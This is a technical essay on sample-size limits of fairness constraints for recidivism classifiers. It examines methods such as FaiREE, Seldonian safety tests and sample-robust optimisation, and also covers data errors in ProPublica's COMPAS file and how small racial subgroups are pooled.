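Recent studies mostly set aside a fixed proportion of the data for enforcing the constraint. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) trains on 50% of the data and sets decision thresholds on another 20%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reserves 40% of the training portion of its tabular datasets, or 24% of all records, for the correction. When Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairret on the Adult data, they used 40% for training and 30% to enforce the constraint.

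The table shows what these proportions would mean in ProPublica's file. The counts and margins are calculated, with recall at 42%.

| Proportions from | Share used for the constraint | Re-arrested members of the pooled group | 95% margin for their recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Operationalizing Fairness* | 20% | 77 | ±11.0 points |
| *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* | 24% | 92 | ±10.1 points |
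| Delaney and colleagues, Adult | 30% | 115 | ±9.0 points |
| Delaney and colleagues, COMPAS | 67% | 258 | ±6.0 points |

The margin in the last row leaves out the bias from overfitting, since those records also trained the model.

Whether a held-out correction helps enough to justify a smaller training set is an open question in research on multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues. On some benchmarks in those experiments, models with an ordinary calibration step that ignores groups were better calibrated within groups than models that gave up training data for a separate multicalibration step. However, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found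 that a correction on a separate calibration set generally reduced the error further, except on one dataset where the uncorrected model was already well calibrated.

These results concern calibration, not recall, so they are only indirect evidence about equal opportunity. They fit the calculation above, in that a correction helps when the original model leaves enough error to correct. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also explain why small groups make the usual correction difficult. It sorts people into bins by predicted probability and adjusts each bin separately, so the adjustment for a bin with too few people fails on new data. If 24% of ProPublica's file were used for the correction, ten equally full bins would each contain about 26 members of the pooled group.

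Cross-validation uses every record both to train models and to set thresholds. Each record gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, and the thresholds can then use all of these predictions. In OxonFair's COMPAS experiment, that would have kept all 258 re-arrested members of the pooled group while removing most of the overfitting. According to Delaney and colleagues, the IBM toolkit AIF360 already uses cross-validation to set thresholds, but it supports only two groups. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) adds to the statistical theory of repeated splitting by proving a central limit theorem for estimates that combine many splits. Its examples include differences between groups in error and classification rates.

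*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) keeps the fairness penalty on the training data but uses a method, SAFER, designed to stop the model from fitting noise in small groups. SAFER penalizes a gap very little until the evidence for it passes a threshold close to the usual 5% significance level. The penalty then grows with the part of the gap beyond that threshold. For audits on new data, the paper calculates a similar excess, the gap minus its margin of error, using the intervals that Ferrara and colleagues developed. For example, the pooled group's recall under COMPAS is 23 points below everyone else's, with a margin of ±9 points, so the excess is 14 points.

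SAFER made better predictions on COMPAS than three other penalties at settings that at least halved the average excess, but the significance threshold does not seem to be the reason. In a harder version of the experiment, with 993 training records and 35 combinations of protected characteristics, removing the threshold made no difference. The threshold did matter on the German credit data, where almost no gap was statistically significant. Without it, a strong fairness penalty raised the model's loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same loss as giving everyone a 50% chance. However, when a small group has a real gap but too few members for the gap to reach significance, SAFER does little to reduce it.

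## Methods that guarantee a limit on unfairness, or decline to

Fairlearn, OxonFair and most other tools return a classifier even if the data don't show that it will meet the limit for new people. A few methods accept a classifier only if the data show, with the certainty the user requires, that it will meet the limit. Some of these return nothing when no classifier qualifies.

### How FaiREE chooses thresholds

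*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) sets a separate threshold for each group, as OxonFair does, but accepts a threshold only after calculating how far its recall could be off. The user chooses a tolerance α and an acceptable probability of failure δ, such as 5%. It also needs a trained classifier and held-out records.

For equal opportunity, FaiREE first ranks the scores of the re-arrested people in each group from lowest to highest and treats each score as a possible threshold. Suppose a group has n re-arrested people and the threshold is the k-th lowest score. The share of the group's re-arrested people in the whole population who would score at or below that threshold is unknown, but it follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, however the scores themselves are distributed. With 126 re-arrested people and a threshold at the 51st lowest score, the classifier flags 75 of the 126, or 60%.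 Recall among new people will then lie between about 51% and 68% with 95% probability.

The second step compares pairs of thresholds, one for each group. If R₁ and R₀ are the two groups' recall in the population, FaiREE keeps a pair only if

Pr(|R₁ − R₀| > α) ≤ δ

It estimates this probability by drawing 1,000 random values from the Beta distributions. To save time, it pairs each threshold only with its best partner, which it finds using the formula behind FairBayes, Zeng and colleagues' method.

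Finally, FaiREE estimates the error rate of each remaining pair and keeps the most accurate one. Choosing among many pairs makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by luck, so the theorem about the final classifier divides the allowed probability of failure by the number of candidate pairs.

### The COMPAS test with men and women

Li and colleagues tested FaiREE on 5,278 COMPAS records, which they split at random 500 times, with 1,056 people in the test data each time. The protected attribute was gender. The table gives the recall gap between men and women in percentage points. In 95% of the splits, the gap was no larger than the figure in the fourth column.

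| Method | Tolerance | Average gap | 95th percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBayes | 7 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 65.8% |
| FairBayes | 10 | 10.9 | 18.6 | 65.8% |
| FairBayes | 14 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65.9% |
| FaiREE, equal opportunity | 7 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 65.4% |
| FaiREE, equal opportunity | 10 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 66.0% |
| FaiREE, equal opportunity | 14 | 4.2 | 13.1 | 67.2% |
| FaiREE, equalized odds | 7 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 62.3% |
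| FaiREE, equalized odds | 10 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 65.4% |
| FaiREE, equalized odds | 14 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 66.9% |

FaiREE kept the recall gap within the tolerance in at least 95% of splits at every setting, as its guarantee requires, while FairBayes's gap often exceeded it. For equal opportunity, FaiREE's accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than FairBayes's.

The gaps are suspiciously small, though. If women made up the same share of the records as in Chang and Shokri's data, the test data included about 79 re-arrested women. A perfectly fair classifier with a recall of 60% would then show an average gap of about 4.8 points from sampling error alone, nearly twice FaiREE's gap at the strictest tolerance. Counting no re-arrest as the positive outcome would reduce this discrepancy but not remove it.

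The experiment is not evidence about race. Its 5,278 records match the number of Black and white defendants that Zafar and colleagues used in 2017, so it probably left out the pooled group. Women are a reasonable stand-in for that group in size, since the whole sample would include about 390 re-arrested women, and ProPublica's file has 384 re-arrested members of the pooled group. But the strictest tolerance tested was 7 points, not 2.5, and with three groups, all three pairs of recall rates would have to meet the tolerance at once.

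### The smallest group that can have a guarantee

Li and colleagues give a minimum number of re-arrested people in each group:

n ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

For a tolerance of 2.5 points and 95% certainty, the minimum is 146. The pooled group had about 126 re-arrested members in Delaney and colleagues' test data, which would be too few if those people served as the held-out records. With 126, the rule allows a tolerance of 2.9 points at 95% certainty, or 2.5 points at 92%. Adjusting for the choice among 100 candidate pairs would raise the minimum to 328.

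Even these numbers are too optimistic, because the rule gives the group size at which fairness can be guaranteed for a classifier that identifies almost none of the people who will be re-arrested. The rule comes from setting each group's threshold at the highest score of any re-arrested person in that group. The probability that the group's recall among new people still exceeds α is then (1 − α)ⁿ. If this is at most δ/2 in both groups, both recall rates are probably below α, in which case they cannot differ by more than α.

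Such a guarantee is possible even with 126 people if the other group is large. Paired with the 627 re-arrested Black defendants in the same test data, the pooled group could have thresholds that satisfy FaiREE's condition, but only with recall below about 3% or above about 97% in both groups. At a recall of 60%, the best pair of thresholds would meet the limit with a probability of only about 40%. Reaching 95% would take about 2,950 re-arrested people in each group, the same number as for an equivalence test. (All of these figures are calculated.)

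### A safety test that can return nothing

FaiREE has no pair to offer when every pair fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, made this outcome part of the design. The user defines unfair behaviour with a function g that is positive when a classifier breaks the limit, such as the recall gap minus the tolerance. The algorithm must then satisfy

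Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the classifier the algorithm produces from them.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose one candidate that should be accurate and likely to pass a test on the second part. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". Cotter and colleagues' two-dataset method also holds data back, but it uses the held-out data throughout training and always returns a classifier.

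Thomas and colleagues tried this on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting from entrance exams who would have a grade average above 3.0. They limited the differences between men and women under five definitions of fairness, including equal opportunity and equalized odds, and ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data. Their algorithms reliably stayed within all five limits and returned classifiers once they had a reasonable amount of data. Fairlearn and the method by Zafar and colleagues always returned a classifier, but each exceeded the limit under at least one definition.

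The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including runs that return nothing, so a returned classifier does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being fair. If every available candidate were unfair and 4% passed by chance, the guarantee would still hold even though every returned classifier was unfair.

Thomas and colleagues did not use the COMPAS data in these tests, but one can calculate what their safety test would do with the pooled group. At a recall near 60%, the gap between this group and Black defendants has a margin of ±9.4 points, so with a 2.5-point limit the algorithm would refuse every classifier, as an equivalence test would. With a 10-point limit, it would return a perfectly fair classifier about 10% of the time, and with a 15-point limit, about 76% of the time. These figures assume a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues also use, does not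 need that assumption but would widen the margin to about ±19 points.

### Fairness on nearby versions of the training data

In *Improving fairness generalization through a sample-robust optimization method*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) ask instead whether the classifier would still meet the unfairness limit if some of the training records had been missing. They measure robustness by the smallest share of records whose removal would make the classifier exceed the limit.

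The number of people who must be removed to change a group's recall depends heavily on the group's size. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 60% in every group on Delaney and colleagues' training data, which include about 258 re-arrested members of the pooled group. Removing 11 of those whom the classifier missed, about 0.2% of the training data, would raise the group's recall by more than 2.5 points. For Black defendants, the same change would require removing 51 people.

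The exact version of Ferry and colleagues' method requires the limit to hold no matter which records are removed, up to a chosen share. This is slow, and it lowered accuracy considerably on several datasets. Their simpler version, which offers no formal guarantee, requires the limit to hold on the full training data and on each of several random subsets of it.

They tested the simpler version on 4,134 training and 2,038 test records from the COMPAS data, using the same limits as Cotter and colleagues on recall for Black, white, female and male defendants. The table gives averages over 100 runs with the ordinary Lagrangian. The violation is again the worst group's, in percentage points.

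| Method | Training error | Test violation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26.5% | 6.4 | 33.0% |
| One dataset | 26.4% | 2.5 | 32.8% |
| Two datasets | 23.5% | 0.1 | 35.2% |
| 10 random subsets | 29.5% | −0.6 | 32.6% |
| 30 random subsets | 30.7% | −1.1 | 32.6% |
| 50 random subsets | 31.0% | −1.2 | 32.2% |

With 50 subsets, the network met the limit on average and made about 61 fewer wrong predictions than with two datasets. It also fitted the training data less closely than the other networks did, so the subsets may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, and a simpler network might have done as well. The subsets helped less with Cotter and colleagues' main algorithm. The violation fell only from 1.9 points to between 1.3 and 1.5, and the error rose slightly.

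The pooled group was not one of the four groups, and random subsets would be a hard test for it. If each subset contained a random half of the training records, the gap between the pooled group and Black defendants would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points across subsets. A classifier with no gap on the full training data would stay within 2.5 points on all of ten such subsets only about once in 430 attempts. Training can search for a classifier that passes, but a flexible model might pass by fitting those particular subsets.

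### Using records without a known race

Larger samples would help all of these methods, and some organisations have many records that lack only the person's race. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses such records by estimating the probability that each person is Black from their name and, where possible, their address. This method needs the true race for only a small part of the data.

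Two estimates of the gap in recall use each person's probability of being Black. Suppose recall is 60% for Black people and 50% for others. Half of the re-arrested people have a 70% probability of being Black and half have a 30% probability. Recall is then 57% in the first half and 53% in the second. The first estimate weights each person by these probabilities and gives a gap of only 1.6 points, because each person counts partly toward both groups. The second estimate is the slope of a regression. Recall rises by 4 points as the probability rises by 40, which implies a gap of 10 points between probabilities of 0% and 100%.

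In this example the regression gives exactly the right answer. If, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black are flagged more often, the regression overstates the gap. Elzayn and colleagues prove that under two conditions of this kind, the true gap lies between the two estimates. During training, they keep the regression estimate, computed on all records, within the limit and use the records with known race to enforce the conditions.

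The main test of the method used voter records from the company L2 for 150,000 people in Florida, of whom 1,500 had a known race in the training data. The task was to predict who voted in 2016. Limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points were each applied to the gap between Black and other voters on three measures, making twelve cases: the share predicted to vote, the false positive rate and recall. The method met the limit on the test data in all twelve. Training only on the records with known race met it in none. Of two earlier methods, one met it in one case and the other in none. One of the two did not cover the share predicted to vote, so only eight cases applied to it. A case counted as met if the average gap over ten trials was within the limit, so individual trials may have exceeded it.

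In the 2023 version, Elzayn and colleagues report that the method consistently met its limits on 6,128 COMPAS records, about 613 of them with known race. In the version published in 2024, they report that it succeeded in 34 of 36 experiments. Some of the COMPAS limits were loose, including one at 24 points.

These results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a group with few members. Black voters make up 14% of the Florida file, about the pooled group's share of ProPublica's file, but in the Florida file that is 21,000 people out of 150,000. ProPublica's file already lists everyone's race, so the method could add re-arrested members to the pooled group only if someone found more defendants. The method handles two groups at a time, and Elzayn and colleagues leave a direct extension to several groups for later work.

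### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods cover more kinds of constraint. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first choose target error rates that each group's scores can achieve, then change as few predictions as possible to reach them. On the COMPAS data and a larger set of income records, they simultaneously satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal PPVs, all approximately. By Chouldechova's identity, equalized odds and equal PPVs conflict when base rates differ, so the tolerances must be wide enough to allow both.

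*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proves a guarantee for any number of groups, but the guarantee contains terms divided by the smallest group's share of the data. Adding the pooled group to Black and white defendants would lower that share from 40% to 15%, making one divided by the share 2.7 times as large. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers guarantees that hold over a range of group shares, which could help when a county's population differs from the training data. Tests of any such guarantee on three or more racial groups are hard to find.

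### Useless decisions or no decision

A classifier can meet a fairness guarantee by making useless predictions. Ferry and colleagues prove that if a limit on recall gaps must hold on every possible subset of the training data, the classifier has to flag either all of the re-arrested people or none of them. FaiREE came close to this on the Adult data. With a 7-point tolerance for equalized odds, its average recall gap was 0.2 points, but its accuracy was 51.2%, compared with about 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. Flagging nearly all of the high earners and about 64% of everyone else would produce an accuracy of 51.2%. With a 10-point tolerance, accuracy was 84.5%.

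One threshold per group usually can't equalize both error rates, and the strict limit seems to have left only extreme thresholds. Scarce data are not the main explanation, since the Adult data have 45,222 records. A small group makes the problem worse, though, because the uncertainty in its estimated error rates rules out most moderate thresholds too.

Refusing to return a classifier avoids this, and defenders of refusal argue that it also shows the user that the data are insufficient. For the pooled group that would be correct and useful, since a developer could calculate how many more records to collect. But "no solution found" can also mean that the classifier is unfair or that no accurate classifier can meet the limit. Reporting the measured gap with its interval would help distinguish these cases. If the margin is 9 points, a developer who sees a gap of 1 point needs more data, while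 one who sees a gap of 20 points needs a different classifier.

A refusal also keeps the user's existing practice in place. Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The algorithm kept the existing treatment until it could show that a new one would not cause more low blood sugar. Waiting is sensible if the existing treatment is acceptable. In Broward County, the existing practice was COMPAS, whose recall differed by 30 points between Black defendants and the pooled group. Refusing every new classifier until one meets a 2.5-point limit would leave that gap unchanged.

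## What is wrong with the COMPAS records, and who is in the pooled group

ProPublica's file contains nearly a thousand re-arrested people who should not be there, and almost every calculation so far has used the file uncorrected. Removing them cuts the number of re-arrested people in the pooled group by almost a third.

### 998 people too many

ProPublica collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for two full years. It dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people kept this way. Of the defendants scored in each quarter up to March 2014, 35% to 38% were re-arrested. For those scored in the next three quarters, the rate in the file is 99% or 100%.

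Without the 998 people, the overall re-arrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein checked this against the 10,331 people in the data before ProPublica applied its two-year rule. A survival analysis, which includes each person for as long as the records cover them, estimated that 34% were re-arrested within two years.

The table shows how the correction changes the results for the COMPAS score. The pooled group's figures come from subtracting Barenstein's counts for Black and white defendants from the totals.

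| Measure | All, original | All, corrected | Pooled group, original | Pooled group, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% | 36.1% | 28.0% |
| Share of flagged people re-arrested (PPV) | 61.4% | 52.4% | 55.7% | 46.9% |
| Share of unflagged people not re-arrested | 68.8% | 76.1% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Recall | 62.6% | 62.7% | 41.9% | 42.6% |
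| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people who were not re-arrested, and the correction removes none of them. Recall could have changed, but it stayed almost the same because COMPAS had flagged 62.4% of the 998 extra people, nearly the same share as among the other re-arrested defendants. The PPV is the share of flagged people who were re-arrested, so it falls when the base rate falls.

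Accuracy also depends on that mix. Among all defendants, COMPAS was right about 63% of those who were re-arrested and 68% of those who were not, so removing re-arrested people barely changes accuracy. In the pooled group those shares are about 42% and 81%, so removing re-arrested people raises accuracy by more than 3 points.

Even an unchanged accuracy looks worse after the correction, because the baseline it is compared with rises. Flagging nobody as likely to reoffend is right for 55% of defendants in the original file and 64% in the corrected one, only 2 points below COMPAS. For the pooled group, flagging nobody is right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for COMPAS.

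ProPublica's main finding holds, since the false positive rates are still 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The difference in PPV, the measure Northpointe preferred, grows from 4 percentage points to 6.

Barenstein writes that the practical importance of the mistake "may be limited", partly because Northpointe is unlikely to have made it when developing the score. That is reasonable for COMPAS itself, but the mistake matters more for classifiers that researchers train on the file, because these learn the inflated re-arrest rate. If the extra people resemble the other re-arrested defendants, then when such a classifier predicts a 50% chance of re-arrest, the true chance is about 41%. The usual threshold of one half would then flag too many people in every group. A classifier that used the screening date could also learn that everyone scored after April 1, 2014 was re-arrested.

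### What the correction does to the small group

Correcting the records shrinks the pooled group from 1,064 people to 945, and its re-arrested members from 384 to 265. Delaney and colleagues evidently used the uncorrected file, because the 350 group members in their test set are 33% of the original group. A corrected test set with the same proportion of the group would have about 87 re-arrested members instead of 126.

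By the formula for sampling error, the 95% margin for the pooled group's recall would widen from ±8.6 to ±10.4 points. One person would change recall by 1.1 points, so the 2.5-point tolerance would equal about two people. The margin for the gap in recall between the pooled group and Black defendants would widen from ±9.4 to ±11.3 points at a recall of 60%.

Collecting enough data also becomes harder. At a base rate of 28%, estimating the pooled group's recall to within 2.5 points takes roughly 5,300 members in the test data, compared with 4,100 before.

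### Wrong matches, missing people and recorded race

ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, which clerks had sometimes entered incorrectly. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong, with a margin of ±1.8 points. At that rate, about three of the 87 re-arrested people in the pooled group would have someone else's record, which is more than the tolerance of two people. Some wrong matches would not change the recorded outcome, but the error rate may differ between groups.

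ProPublica also dropped 719 of the 11,757 defendants scored before trial because it found no case or arrest information for them. It left out the last 756 people on its list too, although it could have followed many of them for two years, and Barenstein could not determine why. If defendants moved away and were arrested in another state, the Florida records may not show it. The age column is also wrong, because it gives people's age in April 2016 instead of their age when they were scored.

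The race labels come from the sheriff's office. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people recorded as Black. If the same is true in Broward County, the errors fall mainly on white defendants and the pooled group. The categories make this worse by treating Hispanic as a race, while the US census treats it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. A Black Hispanic defendant is therefore recorded as either Black or Hispanic, but not both.

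Errors in recorded race usually make groups look more alike. If 10% of the re-arrested people listed in each of two groups really belonged to the other, the measured recall gap would be 80% of the true one. A classifier could then meet a limit on the recall gap between the recorded groups but exceed it between the actual ones.

### Arrests in place of offences

The effect of using arrests as the outcome depends on which rate a constraint equalizes. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and a classifier flags 60% of these reoffenders and 20% of everyone else. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% in group B. If arrests do not depend on anything the classifier uses, measured recall is 60% in both groups, which matches the true recall. But the measured false positive rate is 27% in A and 35% in B, although the true rate is 20% in both. The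 difference arises because the data count flagged reoffenders who escape arrest as false positives, and B has more of them. A constraint that equalized the measured false positive rates would therefore make the true ones unequal.

Equal opportunity is more reliable in this example, but the condition it depends on is doubtful for the COMPAS data. Most classifiers use earlier arrests to make predictions. Where police patrol heavily, people are likely to have both longer records and more re-arrests. Recall can therefore be higher among people who are re-arrested than among all who reoffend, and the difference can vary between groups.

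Judges' decisions also distort the outcome data. Defendants have little chance of being re-arrested while in jail, so the data show what happened to people after release but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Bao and colleagues add that many criminal cases end within two years. Some of the re-arrests therefore came after the period that a pretrial release decision is supposed to cover.

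### Whether to keep using the file

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a general test of new fairness methods, partly because of these flaws. They also argue that a fairer score need not lead to fairer decisions. Judges can ignore the score, and some studies suggest that they depart from recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Readers may still take a paper that reports smaller gaps on COMPAS as evidence for a criminal justice reform.

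Bao and colleagues also object that researchers who treat the file as a benchmark stop thinking about what its columns mean, for example when they apply equal opportunity with re-arrest as the positive outcome. They blame publishing habits for much of this. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment reviewers request, and leaving out a familiar dataset can get their paper rejected, so they repeat flawed experiments. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for general tests, and collaboration with criminal justice researchers for work about courts. They do not want researchers to abandon criminal justice data altogether.

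The COMPAS file remains popular for understandable reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles and found COMPAS in 81 of them, second only to the Adult data with 118. The survey raises many of the same objections but lists three merits of the popular datasets: the records come from real human processes, they include protected attributes, and the groups have different base rates. Courts also care about predicting re-arrest, whereas few people need to do the Adult task, which is to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 in 1994. Researchers who use a known dataset also signal that they did not invent data to suit their method.

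Another reason to use COMPAS is to compare results with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still uses COMPAS because the paper improves on a method first tested on that data. It presents its results only as a technical comparison and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth.

That is a defensible use, and so is studying how sampling error affects a constraint, because a recall calculated from 87 people is imprecise whether or not their arrests reflect their offences. But a simulation would show the effect of sampling error more directly, since the researcher would know the true recall and could vary the group's size. COMPAS is least suitable as proof that a method makes decisions fairer for Black, Hispanic or Native American defendants, which is what papers most often use it for.

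### Who is in the pooled group

Hispanic defendants make up three-fifths of the pooled group, and most of the rest are people the sheriff's office marked as "Other". The first column of counts below comes from the full Elements of Data Science file. The last two columns are calculated for a corrected 33% test set, assuming each subgroup has the same re-arrest rate and a recall of 42%.

| Subgroup | People in the original file | Re-arrested people in the test set | 95% margin for recall |
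|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 637 | 52 | ±13 points |
| Other | 377 | 31 | ±17 points |
| Asian | 32 | 3 | too few to estimate |
| Native American | 18 | 1 or 2 | too few to estimate |
| Pooled group | 1,064 | 87 | ±10 points |

There is some evidence that COMPAS treats these subgroups differently. ProPublica's regression, which found higher scores for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, also covered these subgroups. A positive coefficient means that defendants in that subgroup were more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. The subgroup counts come from Responsibly, a fairness toolkit that loads the same sample, except for the count of 11 Native American defendants, which is found by subtraction. The odds ratios are calculated from the coefficients.

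| Category | People | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 509 | −0.428 | 0.128 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.84) |
| Other | 343 | −0.826 | 0.162 | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.60) |
| Asian | 31 | −0.254 | 0.478 | 0.78 (0.30 to 1.98) |
| Native American | 11 | 1.394 | 0.766 | 4.0 (0.9 to 18) |

Hispanic defendants and those marked "Other" had clearly lower odds of a medium or high score than comparable white defendants. For Native American defendants, the estimated odds were four times as high as for comparable white defendants, but the interval runs from slightly lower odds to odds 18 times as high. With only 11 Native American defendants, the data can neither establish a serious disparity for this group nor rule one out.

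Such a disparity would barely change the pooled rate. The file has 18 Native American defendants, and about 12 of them would not have been re-arrested if the pooled group's original base rate applied to them. If a classifier wrongly flagged all 12, instead of the two expected at the group's usual false positive rate, the pooled rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within a 2.5-point tolerance.

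Pooling can hide differences between larger subgroups too. If recall were 36% for Hispanic defendants and 51% for the rest, pooled recall would still be 42%.

### A separate study of Hispanic defendants

*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else in ProPublica's data, using the 6,172 people in the regression sample and 4,020 scored for violent re-arrest. Hispanic defendants were re-arrested 20% less often than others, and 41% less often for violent offences. The groups did not differ significantly in age or sex.

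COMPAS was worse at predicting re-arrest among Hispanic defendants than among non-Hispanic defendants. On its ten-point scale, non-Hispanic defendants who were re-arrested had scored at least two points higher on average than those who were not. Among Hispanic defendants, the difference was about one point. When Hamilton counted only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, recall was 14% for Hispanic defendants and more than twice as high for non-Hispanic defendants. Among people with those scores, 57% of Hispanic defendants and 75% of non-Hispanic defendants were re-arrested.

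A regression showed the same pattern. Each extra point on the score raised the odds of re-arrest by 32% across all defendants, but by significantly less for Hispanic defendants (p = 0.015). Hamilton concludes that COMPAS overpredicts Hispanic defendants' risk, but the evidence for general re-arrest is mixed. Hispanic defendants with high scores were re-arrested less often than other defendants with high scores, but across the whole scale the overprediction was not statistically significant (p = 0.380). For violent re-arrest it was significant (p = 0.04), but only narrowly, and the study included many tests.

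Some of the details rest on small numbers. Hamilton's percentages imply that only about 45 Hispanic defendants had high scores, so the 57% figure has a margin of error of roughly ±14 points. On the violence scale, the re-arrest rate for Hispanic defendants was 0% at a score of 7, rose at 8 and 9, and returned to 0% at 10. Hamilton treats this as a failure of the score, but chance alone could produce the pattern if Hispanic defendants made up the same share of both samples. In that case, only about 33 were re-arrested for violence, an average of three per score.

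The comparison group is also mixed, since 56% of the non-Hispanic defendants are Black. A comparison with white defendants alone could show smaller differences in recall. The study also uses the uncorrected sample. If Hispanic defendants lost the same share of re-arrested people as the pooled group, the 57% would fall to about 48%, and the figure for others to about 68%. Hamilton thinks cultural differences probably explain the weaker predictions, but this can't be tested with the data.

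### Pooled or separate figures

Pooling makes the estimates more precise. The margin of error for recall is ±10 points for the pooled group, compared with ±13 for Hispanic defendants alone, and a fairness constraint needs a usable estimate. Constraints on all six recorded categories would involve 15 pairwise gaps, several of them calculated from a handful of people, so a training method that tried to close them all would mostly be fitting noise.

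For Hispanic defendants, though, pooling adds only 3 points of precision, a small benefit given that it hides whether a classifier works for these 637 people. Researchers could report this group separately, and Hamilton's study shows that large differences for it can be detected in the file. This is easier when evaluating an existing score, because every record can be used as test data.

The Asian and Native American defendants are too few for any rate to mean much, but a report can still give their counts of true and false positives and negatives. Readers could then see if, for example, 10 of 12 Native American defendants had been wrongly flagged, and could ask for more data or a review of those cases.

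Courts have disagreed about what should happen when nobody has tested a score on a small group. Hamilton describes *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), in which the Canadian Supreme Court ruled for an Indigenous prisoner because no study had validated certain risk assessments for Indigenous people. Two years earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing, with a written warning that it may disproportionately classify minorities as high risk. A pooled result could be mistaken for the missing validation even if the pool included almost no one from the small group.

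Pooling can do more direct harm when a method sets one threshold for the whole group. To raise the pooled group's recall towards that of Black defendants, OxonFair would lower the group's threshold, which would flag more people in every subgroup, including Native American defendants. Their odds of a medium or high COMPAS score may already be several times those of comparable white defendants.
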